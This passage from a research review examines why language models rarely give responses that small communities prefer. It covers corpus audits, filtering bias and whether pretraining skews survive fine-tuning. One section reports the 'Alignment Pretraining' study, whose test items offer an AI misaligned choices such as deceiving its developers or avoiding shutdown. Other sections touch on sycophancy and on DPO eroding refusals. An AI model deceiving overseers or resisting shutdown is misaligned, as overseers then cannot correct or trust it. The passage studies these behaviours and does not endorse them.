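Raheja and Pochhi see a case for methods that use no reference model, or that average over several, because DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated for rare responses. A developer can also get the rare responses from outside the model. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on a community's own posts as particularly effective for niche communities when lighter methods are not enough. This avoids the sampling problem because the model doesn't have to produce a rare response before learning from it. A third option is to leave the main model unchanged.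 Modular Pluralism, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, combines a base model with separate models for particular communities. This is slower and more complicated to use, since several models have to run and another has to merge their answers.

The most developed argument concerns the KL penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that it combines two things a developer might want to control separately. It can be written as

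KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the model gives responses that are improbable under the reference model. The entropy H(π) is high when the model's responses are varied. Standard training gives both the same weight, β, so a developer who lowers β to escape the reference model's skew also lowers the incentive for variety. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, α. For two competing responses, the best solution is then

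new odds = (old odds)^(β/α) × (odds that a rater prefers the response)^(1/α).

In the earlier case, a faith-based reply starts at 2 percent and raters split evenly between it and a secular one. Standard training leaves the faith-based reply at 2 percent. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it rises to about 40 percent with the same corpus, base model and raters.

Raising α also has a drawback, because it makes every difference in reward count for less, including the difference between a good reply and a bad one. Slocum and colleagues find that quality begins to fall when α is high, and they recommend a setting between standard training and proportional representation.

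Supporters of this view disagree about which part of the procedure is at fault. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, and treats the penalty as partly offsetting the loss. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing it, so that success with a rare outcome counts for more.

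The case against average reward seems stronger, because removing the penalty makes the collapse complete. In practice, both diagnoses lead to an objective that rewards variety directly, but neither remedy helps with a response that training never samples.

The procedure view predicts that developers can make rare responses common without changing the pretraining corpus, and that some procedures will need much less data and computing power than others. The corpus still affects how much is needed. The view's weakness is that it can be hard to refute. If "procedure" includes enough new data and computing power to train another model, any response is reachable. The view is testable only with a limit on these resources, such as a number of examples that a small community could realistically write.

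### How people combine the views

Few researchers hold only one of these views. Despite its subtitle, *The Culture Funnel* attributes much of the problem to post-training, where mathematics and code crowd out cultural material that the corpus did contain. Itzhak and colleagues give pretraining the larger role but accept that fine-tuning changes how a bias appears. Lake and colleagues found that fine-tuning does not extend the base model, which fits the corpus view, but they also succeeded in prompting base models, which fits the hidden-response view. *Spectrum Tuning* combines the hidden-response and procedure views, arguing that current post-training hides a base model's range and that a different kind of post-training can fix this.

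The limit may also differ between communities. English-speaking Christians have written an enormous amount, so if a model rarely offers them a blessing, a shortage of text is unlikely to be the reason. A shortage is much more plausible for a small community that passes on its customs mostly by word of mouth.

### Four questions that separate the views

The corpus view gains support if the communities that models serve badly also have little text in the corpus, and especially if service improves steadily as the amount of text increases. If a community is well represented but models still rarely produce its preferred responses, the cause is more likely to be post-training or the procedure. Document counts can overstate how well a community is represented, because writing about it may come mostly from outsiders, and a large collection of sermons contains few replies to a stranger's message about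 grief.

Even if the corpus is skewed, the effects of that skew may not survive fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues describe a test for this, in which two different base models are fine-tuned on the same data. Pretraining has the stronger influence if the finished models still differ as their base models did, and the fine-tuning data does if they become alike. On the hidden-response view, the default would change but the underlying knowledge would persist. On the procedure view, the result would depend on how strong the penalty is and how long training lasts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining text shaped models' baseline tendencies, but that later fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad advice overrode them. This counts against a strong version of the corpus view, but it shows only that fine-tuning can displace a tendency, which may be easier than teaching a model the customs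 of a community it has hardly read about.

The corpus and hidden-response views disagree mainly about whether rare responses are absent or merely not the default. If a base model often gives faith-based replies but its fine-tuned version seldom does, that would favor the hidden-response view. So would good replies to a prompt that asks for variety without naming a religion. If even detailed prompts yield only stereotypes or mistakes, the corpus view looks more plausible. Members of the community have to judge the replies, since an outsider may not notice when a reply uses the wrong prayer. The procedure view would gain support if prompting works and a modified objective can change the default, but standard fine-tuning cannot.

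The last question is whether fine-tuning can add responses that the base model hardly ever produces. The corpus view predicts that it will fail, or that the model will repeat its training examples without applying them to new situations. If fine-tuning succeeded with a modest number of examples, on prompts unlike those in training and without damaging other abilities, that would be strong evidence for the procedure view. It would also show that the hidden-response view, on which there is little to add, is incomplete. Supporters of the corpus view could reply that fine-tuning on a community's writing is just more pretraining. That reply becomes more reasonable as the amount of text grows, and continued pretraining, in which an existing model learns to continue new raw text, could be classed as either fine-tuning or pretraining.

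## Whose writing is in the corpus and what filtering removes

If the corpus view is right, the communities that models serve badly will also have written little of their training data. Checking this means tracing text from the people who wrote it to the training data, and text is lost at every step. Audits have measured some of these losses well, especially for languages and varieties of English, but they can rarely identify who wrote a page. A community's share of the corpus is also only a rough guide to how likely a model is to produce the responses that community prefers.

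### From people to the crawl

Roughly a quarter of the world's people do not use the internet, and most internet users read far more than they write. Long public writing comes disproportionately from people who publish for work or as a hobby, and who write in languages with an established written form.

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that a program collects by following links. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, point out that it omits pages behind a login, so much of social media is missing. It does include some social media, such as Facebook's public posts, pages and groups. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, rank the sites in the crawl by how often they lie on the shortest path of links between other sites, and Facebook is among the highest.

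A crawler cannot reach most condolences, because people mostly console each other in person, in cards and in private messages. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) took some of its test material from transcripts of ten focus groups about grief and loss in Harlem's African American community. Conversations like these seldom appear on the open web.

English made up 42.08 percent of the November 2025 crawl and Russian 6.48 percent, according to *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025). Developers have often raised the English share much higher. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) collects published figures of about 93 percent for GPT-3 and 90 percent for Llama 2 and Claude 2. These models are old, and newer ones may well be more multilingual. But raising English from 42 to 90 percent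 cuts the combined share of all other languages by more than four fifths.

Sorting pages by language causes further losses. FineWeb and FineWeb2 are open corpora built from Common Crawl, the first in English and the second in more than a thousand languages. According to *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), FineWeb2 uses a classifier to guess each page's language and keeps the page only if the classifier's confidence meets the threshold for that language. It then applies quality filters and removes near-duplicates. Such classifiers make mistakes. Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) checked 205 language-specific corpora from multilingual web collections by hand and found mislabeled languages among them. A page that switches between a local language and English, as many people do when they write informally, is likely to be rejected.

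### Where the pages come from

The best-known early audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* by Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), covers C4, a cleaned English web crawl that Google made to train its T5 model. According to San Martín, the audit found that 51.3 percent of pages were hosted in the United States and 3.4 percent in India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations.

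A server's location is weak evidence of who wrote a page, since an Indian newspaper can rent a server in Virginia. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) instead inferred countries from web addresses, using clues such as a country domain (.de) or a country code in the path (/uk/). They could assign a country to 25.6 percent of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2. In a sample of the labels they trusted most, the label matched the server's country only 22 percent of the time and the country declared by the page 41 percent of the time. They warn against reading the labels as the location or identity of authors.

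The largest combination of language and country in the collection is English from the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents, even though British people have almost certainly not written more of the English web than Americans. The United Kingdom likely ranks first because British sites often use .uk, while American sites mostly use .com, which doesn't indicate a country.

The regional totals are still informative if one reads them with this in mind.

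| Region | Documents in English | Documents in the region's other main languages |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 719.0 million | 0.3 million |
| Caribbean | 66.5 million | 3.6 million |
| Middle Africa | 20.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Central America | 18.8 million | 33.9 million |
| Central Asia | 4.7 million | 15.7 million |

Oceania's total is unsurprising because the region includes Australia and New Zealand. Middle Africa's is stranger because most countries there use French or Portuguese as an official language. English's 13-to-1 lead there suggests that many of these pages were not written by or for local people.

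A large document count can also come from very few sources, which can make a country's writers seem better represented than they are. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 combinations of language and country, and in 34 percent of them more than half of the documents came from a single site. In 83 combinations, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translation.

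However, very little is missing altogether. Al Ghussin and colleagues crossed 19 world regions with 14 cultural topics, such as values or social relationships, and found at least 50 documents for each of the 266 combinations, although the amounts differed more than a hundredfold between regions. An earlier version of their analysis found nothing for some regions, including the whole Caribbean, because it used only a small sample of the English data. The topic labels are unreliable (they agreed with human annotators 22 percent of the time), but the finding held when the team scrambled the labels at that error rate. There are gaps at a finer scale. For example, only 546 documents in Chichewa have addresses that point to Malawi, where millions of people speak it, though more may be among the three quarters of documents with no country label.

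### Varieties of English

Auditors can compare varieties of English in a corpus by counting words and grammatical forms. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British variants and counted them in six pretraining corpora. American spellings made up 73 percent of the matched spellings in Wikipedia, 75 percent in C4, 77 percent in a sample of Dolma (the corpus behind the first OLMo models) and 87 percent in a corpus of books. The American share was lower for vocabulary differences, at 61 to 75 percent.

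British English makes up about a quarter of the matched forms, but African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak, is much rarer. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran a classifier over 12 corpora and counted the documents for which this variety was the most likely label. The share was 0.12 percent in Dolma, 0.07 percent in C4, 0.03 percent in FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that keeps only educational pages.

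Even these numbers are probably too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read about a thousand of the C4 texts and found features of the variety in fewer than half. The classifier did worst on the texts it scored highest. Only 23 percent of those scored above 0.9 had such features, and many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

### What the filters take out

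The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. C4's makers dropped every page that contained any word on such a list, so a single swear word would remove a whole page of a bereavement forum. Dodge and colleagues found that this filter disproportionately removed text associated with minorities, including harmless writing by and about gay people.

Based on the counts in Deas and colleagues, the word list removed roughly 8 percent of all documents in C4 but roughly 37 percent of those the classifier labels as African American Language. It reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and the number with that label from 447,032 to 280,604. Some of this removal was intended, because the annotators found more offensive and stereotyped text in the unfiltered version.

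Newer pipelines rely more on quality classifiers, which score a page by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of filter used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as an example of a technical choice that brings developers' values into a model.

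Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied authors more directly in *AboutMe*, collecting millions of "about me" pages on which people and organizations describe themselves. They ran ten filters over the sites. Some quality filters favored sites on certain subjects, and some language classifiers failed to identify pages from certain parts of the world as English, which can exclude Indian or Nigerian authors from an English corpus.

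The experiments in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) use such filters to keep only the top-scoring 10 percent of documents in each language. Selecting within each language stops the classifier from favoring one language over another, but not from favoring some groups over others that share a language. If a community's pages pass half as often as the average page, its share of that language's text falls by half.

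Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on matched samples of African American Language and what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference for good text, although an encyclopedia might be expected to set a formal standard. Most filters also scored transcripts of natural conversation above tweets and song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online for a filter to keep. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

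The largest drop appears after educational filtering. The classifier's count for African American Language is about 30 times lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb. Such a filter probably also removes most condolences, whoever wrote them, because they don't teach anything. Developers use educational filtering because it raises scores on their benchmarks. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that training on FineWeb-Edu gave higher scores on school-style tests, while DCLM, a more conversational corpus, did better on two tests of common sense. The final mix of the two was 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM.

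Benchmark scores can improve without narrowing the sources. Badoni and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of well-connected sites, such as Wikipedia and YouTube, and obscure ones, such as a personal site of creative writing. A model trained on equal parts of each averaged 41.4 percent on 23 tasks, compared with 39.8 percent for one trained on a random sample. This is some evidence that a developer can keep more obscure sites without losing performance, though those sites are not necessarily the work of marginal communities.

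### An audit of toxicity filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrail models on sentences from Common Crawl. The filters were a list of slurs, a list of sexual words also used to build C4, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. Guardrail models are separate models that check prompts and replies for harmful content once a system is in use.

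They report that the list of sexual words flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5 percent of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61.4 percent of the sentences about women and 47.3 percent of those about men. The guardrails also flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often, so content about these groups may be filtered a second time after training.

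These percentages cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Among the flagged sentences that mention transgender people, the sexual word list flagged 76.8 percent. The removal rate for all web pages that mention transgender people could be far lower, and the gap between groups could be larger or smaller.

In the most extreme result, the sexual word list flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences about Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1 and 0.4 percent of the same sentences. Such a high rate on the word list suggests that this sample consisted mostly of pornography or similar advertising. If so, the result reflects how the web mentions Central Americans more than it reflects bias in the filters.

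Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged. The team had oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong. Some of the systems flagged a sentence describing a film character as an African American drag queen, which the students would have kept.

### By a group, about a group and in its language

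A community can appear in a corpus through text its members wrote, text about them, or text in their language. Auditors often measure one of these, and readers mistake it for another.

The Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology, show how much text about a group, text in its language and text by its members can differ. Searching a pretraining corpus for "Amish" would find a lot of text, mostly by outsiders, including tourist guides and romance novels. Searching for Pennsylvania Dutch, which most Amish people speak at home, would find much less, some of it by hobbyists who are not Amish. Neither search would reliably find what Amish people write themselves, which is often in English and for print, such as the letters they send to *The Budget*, a weekly newspaper in Ohio. A model trained on such a corpus might be able to answer many questions about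 Amish funerals, even though its training data included hardly any letters from one Amish family consoling another.

Measurements of real corpora show similar gaps. Annotators in a study by Deas and colleagues judged 51 percent of the C4 texts with features of African American Language unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not look human-written, and the rest included company accounts imitating the style to sell things. At least 12 percent of the documents the classifier picked out shared substantial wording with hip hop lyrics, which native speakers often write but which are a poor guide to how they talk to a friend. The count also misses what African Americans write in mainstream English, which is surely most of what they publish.

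Language is also a poor stand-in for place. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of cultural topics in English pages from India and the United States. The difference was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.002 for most random splits of pages from a single country. The difference between Arabic pages from Egypt and Morocco was slightly larger, so adding Arabic text mostly from Egypt may not do much for Moroccans.

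Even text written by a community's own members may not match the responses they would prefer from a chatbot, so those preferences can't be inferred from the number of documents in their dialect. Deas and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. These users may still want a model that understands their dialect, and more text in that dialect could help.

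### Why authorship is mostly unknown

A crawled page includes an address and some text but no record of the author's age, religion, income or ethnicity, and many pages have no single author. Guessing these traits from names or writing style produces errors that fall unevenly across groups, and labeling strangers by religion or ethnicity without their consent raises separate problems. Self-descriptions avoid the guesswork, but only for people who have a website and choose to mention the trait. Forum comments posted under a nickname give almost no evidence of the writer's traits.

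*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* gives African Americans' share of Wikipedia as 0.05 percent and of news articles as 6 percent. It is unclear whether the Wikipedia figure refers to editors, subjects or something else, so it is weak evidence of underrepresentation.

Developers could disclose the languages and types of sources in their data, but few give a full breakdown. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases of models with downloadable weights against 24 criteria. Thirty-seven releases met the criterion for the size of the training data, but only two met the one for its languages and three the one for its domains, such as news or code. When they compared releases with their successors, scores fell in 11 of 24 cases and rose in six. For example, the first Llama report listed its data sources by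 name with the proportion of each, but later Llama reports have no equivalent list.

The 14 most open releases in that audit also failed the language criterion, but this matters less because outsiders can study their data directly. For closed models, which most people use, outsiders have neither the data nor a detailed description of it. The audits above therefore describe open corpora, and applying their findings to the leading closed models requires assuming that developers filter similar web data in similar ways. That assumption is plausible for the crawl but much less certain for licensed books, private data and text generated by other models.

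### From rare text to an improbable response

Several factors can make p, the probability of a response type under the reference model, differ from a community's share of the corpus. If an auditor found that a community had written 0.1 percent of a corpus, it would therefore be a mistake to substitute 0.001 for p in the formulas.

The first is how often the model sees each document. Developers remove near-duplicates, and some then restore some of the repetition. FineWeb2 calls this rehydration and gives extra weight to some pages that appeared many times in the crawl. Duplicate removal works on whole documents, so it leaves in place a traditional blessing that recurs in thousands of otherwise different obituaries. A model may learn such a blessing well even if the community that uses it wrote little else.

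Sampling weights can matter more. Deas and colleagues found that African American Language makes up 0.0009 percent of documents in FineWeb-Edu and about 0.01 percent in DCLM. If documents were all equally long, *SmolLM2*'s mix of 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM would contain about 0.0045 percent, five times as much as FineWeb-Edu alone. A developer who picked that ratio for its test scores would have changed the variety's share without considering it.

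How often a base model writes the kind of reply a community would write depends most on context, because the model predicts what comes next given the prompt. Suppose a community wrote 1,000 of the million documents in a corpus, or 0.1 percent. If the corpus contains 200 replies to bereaved people and members of the community wrote 40 of them, a base model that matched the corpus would produce their kind of reply 20 percent of the time when the prompt resembled those pages. If the community's 1,000 documents were all sermons, the probability might be close to zero.

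The language of a prompt can affect the language of the reply more than that language's share of the corpus does. A prompt in Chichewa makes a reply in Chichewa far more likely than expected from the language's tiny share of the data. But models generalize across languages, so a grieving person in Malawi might receive a fluent condolence in Chichewa that follows the customs of English-language web pages. Generalization can also help, for example if a model has learned from many traditions that mourners often value a specific memory of the person who died.

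Nayeem and Rafiei traced one feature, the choice between American and British English, from corpus to response. Models wrote mostly American English when the prompt did not specify a variety. Asking for British English shifted the output toward British forms but did not always make them the majority. This is consistent with corpus frequencies shaping defaults, and it shows that a form with about a quarter of the matched examples can be hard to obtain even on request. But the corpus may not be the only cause, because all 21 post-training datasets they checked also favored American forms, by 76 percent overall and 87 percent in one category of safety data. Spelling is also much simpler than how to console someone, so the findings may not extend to responses of that kind.

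If a filter did reduce a response type's probability as much as it reduced the corresponding text, the effect would depend on whether the penalty or sampling is the bottleneck. A thirtyfold drop, like the one between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, would add about 3.4 to the Δ/β needed to make a rare response common, which is achievable with a weak penalty. It would also multiply the number of samples needed by 30, which is harder to manage if the response was already rare.

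With an open corpus, researchers could count the replies to grieving people, sort them by type, and compare the proportions with what a base model trained on that corpus produces for similar prompts. This would show how closely the model's replies to grieving people match those in its corpus, which counts of languages, countries and spellings cannot show.

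## Whether corpus composition survives fine-tuning

A skew in the pretraining corpus affects users only if it outlasts fine-tuning. Some effects last even after millions of fine-tuning examples. But supervised fine-tuning can reset a model's opinions within the first tenth of a training run, at least on topics the fine-tuning data covers. Researchers have mostly tested political opinions, toxicity and safety behavior, so conclusions about a small community's preferred responses must rely on analogy.

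### Documents and models that lean the same way

The simplest comparison is of political opinion. Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from six datasets behind three open models and had two other language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5 percent of the pretraining documents and 2.5 percent of the post-training documents had a political lean. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

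They then compared the documents' stances with the models' on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. The documents' score was the number that supported a policy minus the number that opposed it, divided by their sum. To measure the models' stances, they asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, repeating each statement 2,160 times with varied wording.

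| Dataset | Model | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation between document and model stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | Olmo 3 base | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (midtraining) | Olmo 3 base | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | Olmo 3 after SFT | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3 DPO data | Olmo 3 after DPO | 4.46 | 0.93 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon2-11B | 2.27 | 0.88 |
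| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia-12B | 2.55 | 0.66 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's stances rise and fall from issue to issue exactly in step with the documents'. The average correlation is 0.88, including a further comparison between the final Olmo 3 model and the DPO data. The correlation for the Olmo 3 base model is already about 0.9 before any fine-tuning, and the later stages raise it only slightly.

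These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is calculated from eight points, one per issue, so the 95 percent confidence interval for Dolma 3 runs from 0.62 to 0.99. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the interval includes zero. Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are, so a model whose stances were all half as strong as the documents' would have the same correlation as one that matched them exactly.

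A more serious problem is that the stances in the four pretraining corpora correlate at 0.96 on average, so Olmo 3's stances would probably match Falcon2's corpus about as well as its own. Olmo 3's SFT data also favors the same stances as its pretraining corpus, so the match cannot show which would influence the model more if the two conflicted.

Corpora differ more in viewpoint when they are in different languages. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), a set of six studies in *Nature*, reports that models are more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. It also reports that text scripted or curated by the Chinese state appears in training datasets. Two audits in the paper found that commercial models give more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Those models had gone through post-training,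 so the difference either survived it or came from it. The audits alone cannot show which, because a developer's Chinese and English post-training data may also differ.

### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

Cross-tuning, which Itzhak and colleagues used to study cognitive biases, better separates the influence of the base model from that of the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They then scored every model on 32 biases and checked whether the scores grouped better by base model or by fine-tuning data.

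The main measure, the silhouette score, compares how close each model lies to its own group and to the other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Grouping by base model also scored higher for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

The base model therefore mattered more, but a score of 0.1 indicates only a loose grouping, and the individual biases varied noticeably with the random seed. The difference between base models also may not be due to the corpus alone, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size. In the main experiment, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. This may have given the fine-tuning data less chance to override the base model.

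The influence of pretraining may survive as a tendency to react differently to the same fine-tuning, even when the base models score alike. On a test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After fine-tuning on their own data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When each was fine-tuned on the other's data instead, most of the resulting models still shifted in the same direction as before. An auditor who tested only the base models would have found almost no difference between them.

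Sycophancy, the tendency to give way when a user pushes back, is more weakly linked to the base model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares which moral verdicts and factual claims released models abandon under pressure, using models that share a base but went through different post-training. A model's own DPO checkpoint predicted most of this pattern in the final model, a sibling model from the same base predicted far less, and the base model predicted the least. The exceptions were five Olmo 3 models whose developers skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base, where the base model predicted between 33 and 94 percent of the final pattern.

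These results are consistent with the cross-tuning experiment, because two models from one base can differ a great deal and still resemble each other more than they resemble a model from a different base. But the sycophancy results suggest that a model's behavior departs most from its base during SFT.

### Changing the corpus and keeping the fine-tuning

The most direct test is to change only the corpus. In an early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan news and social media. The models' answers to a political questionnaire moved toward the politics of the added text. The change also affected the hate speech and misinformation classifiers that Feng and colleagues then built from the models. Because neither model was a chat assistant, the experiment could not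 show whether a political lean would survive SFT and preference optimization.

*Alignment Pretraining* covers those stages for a different kind of behavior. It compares four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each with 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, that differ only in their training data about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave badly for one model and well for the other.

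Each test question described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. The team held out the rest to see whether any effect would generalize.

| What the base model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, held-out situations |
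|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model also trained on text about well-behaved AI. Post-training narrowed the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 25.

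The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI was the most misaligned of the four before post-training, but afterward it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary web text. The team suggests that early training on many examples of a behavior makes that behavior easier for post-training to target.

Adding the documents only during midtraining, which took about 500 million tokens, produced most of the benefit. Another model received the same amount during a short extra stage covering the last 1 percent of training. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on such documents throughout.

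The team trained only one model per condition, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting. The fine-tuning data also did little to counter the tendency, since its safety examples were mostly about harmful requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI. One percent of a corpus is also a lot of text. Even the midtraining version's 500 million tokens are roughly 375 million words, or about 4,000 long books, and the documents covered each tested situation thousands of times.

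### Effects that a test after SFT can miss

Text added late in pretraining can also have an effect that is not visible at first. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and finished pretraining each on a different 500 million tokens. They then put all six through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. After SFT, the copies were nearly indistinguishable in refusals, instruction following and general ability.

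DPO on ordinary preference data reduced refusals by 32 percentage points in the copy of the model last trained on general web text, and by 24 points in the copy last trained on text about safety. Reinforcement learning on an unrelated arithmetic task produced a similar difference. Text about mathematics or general discussion of values did little or nothing to preserve refusals.

The safety text had this effect only when it came last and made up a noticeable share of the training so far. When Lu and colleagues made the copies, 500 million tokens was about 1 percent of what the model had been trained on. The same amount made almost no difference when they repeated the experiment on a model already trained on about four trillion tokens. A small community therefore could not count on a modest collection of its writing having a lasting effect just because a developer put it at the end.

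### When more text makes a trait easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found another case in which the effect of the corpus reversed during later training. They pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, the cleaned web crawl, and added varying amounts of text from the notoriously abusive forum 4chan, from 0 to 25 percent of the total.

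The explanation Li and colleagues give is based on how a model stores concepts. At each layer, a model represents text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in the vector space that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. A model has more concepts to store than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and measure it by how closely a concept's direction aligns with its nearest neighbor. In a toy model, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of it made its direction more distinct.

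Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the larger models' internal activity detected toxic text slightly better when the corpus had included 4chan. Li and colleagues tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts the internal activity away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean less toxic text.

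| Method | Corpus with no 4chan | Corpus with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained with 4chan data was initially more toxic than the one trained without it but less toxic after every intervention, though the difference after SFT was less than 2 points. Steering worked best when about 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan and became less effective above that. These models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards, so the best percentage for a large model could be quite different.

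Neither this experiment nor *Alignment Pretraining* tested a community's preferences. By analogy, a base model trained on many condolences from a religious community might represent that way of consoling people more distinctly, and a developer might find it easier to bring out. But Li and colleagues made a trait easier to remove, so if the raters prefer secular replies, extra religious text could presumably make faith-based replies easier to suppress.

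The analogy is also loose because toxicity often shows in single words, while a fitting condolence may depend on knowing a community's customs, and a direction for "religious" would not supply that knowledge.

### What supervised fine-tuning sets

The best evidence that fine-tuning can outweigh pretraining comes from Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, repeatedly pausing training to ask them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. Another language model judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic.

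SFT changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. WildChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and about 72 percent of its relevant examples are neutral. After training on it, a Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, 67 percent of the relevant examples are supportive. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, its probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points, and its probability of a neutral answer hardly rose. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

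Preference optimization on two popular datasets had a much smaller effect, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as minimal. That description seems right for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points. It seems less accurate for climate change, where support rose by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model. Both shifts are larger than the one they attribute to Alpaca.

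They attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected responses mostly differ in style and rarely in stance. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs raised the chosen stance by 53 points when it was already common after SFT, but moved the model only partway toward it when it was rare. PPO barely moved the model unless they weakened the KL penalty. The formula for the optimum predicts the same dependence on the starting point, except that here the starting point is the SFT model rather than the base model.

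A result from much larger models agrees with this. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), a Google DeepMind interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored close to the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, on tests of safety and alignment. The team attributes this to the combination of pretraining and SFT and does not claim that the finding applies to other model families.

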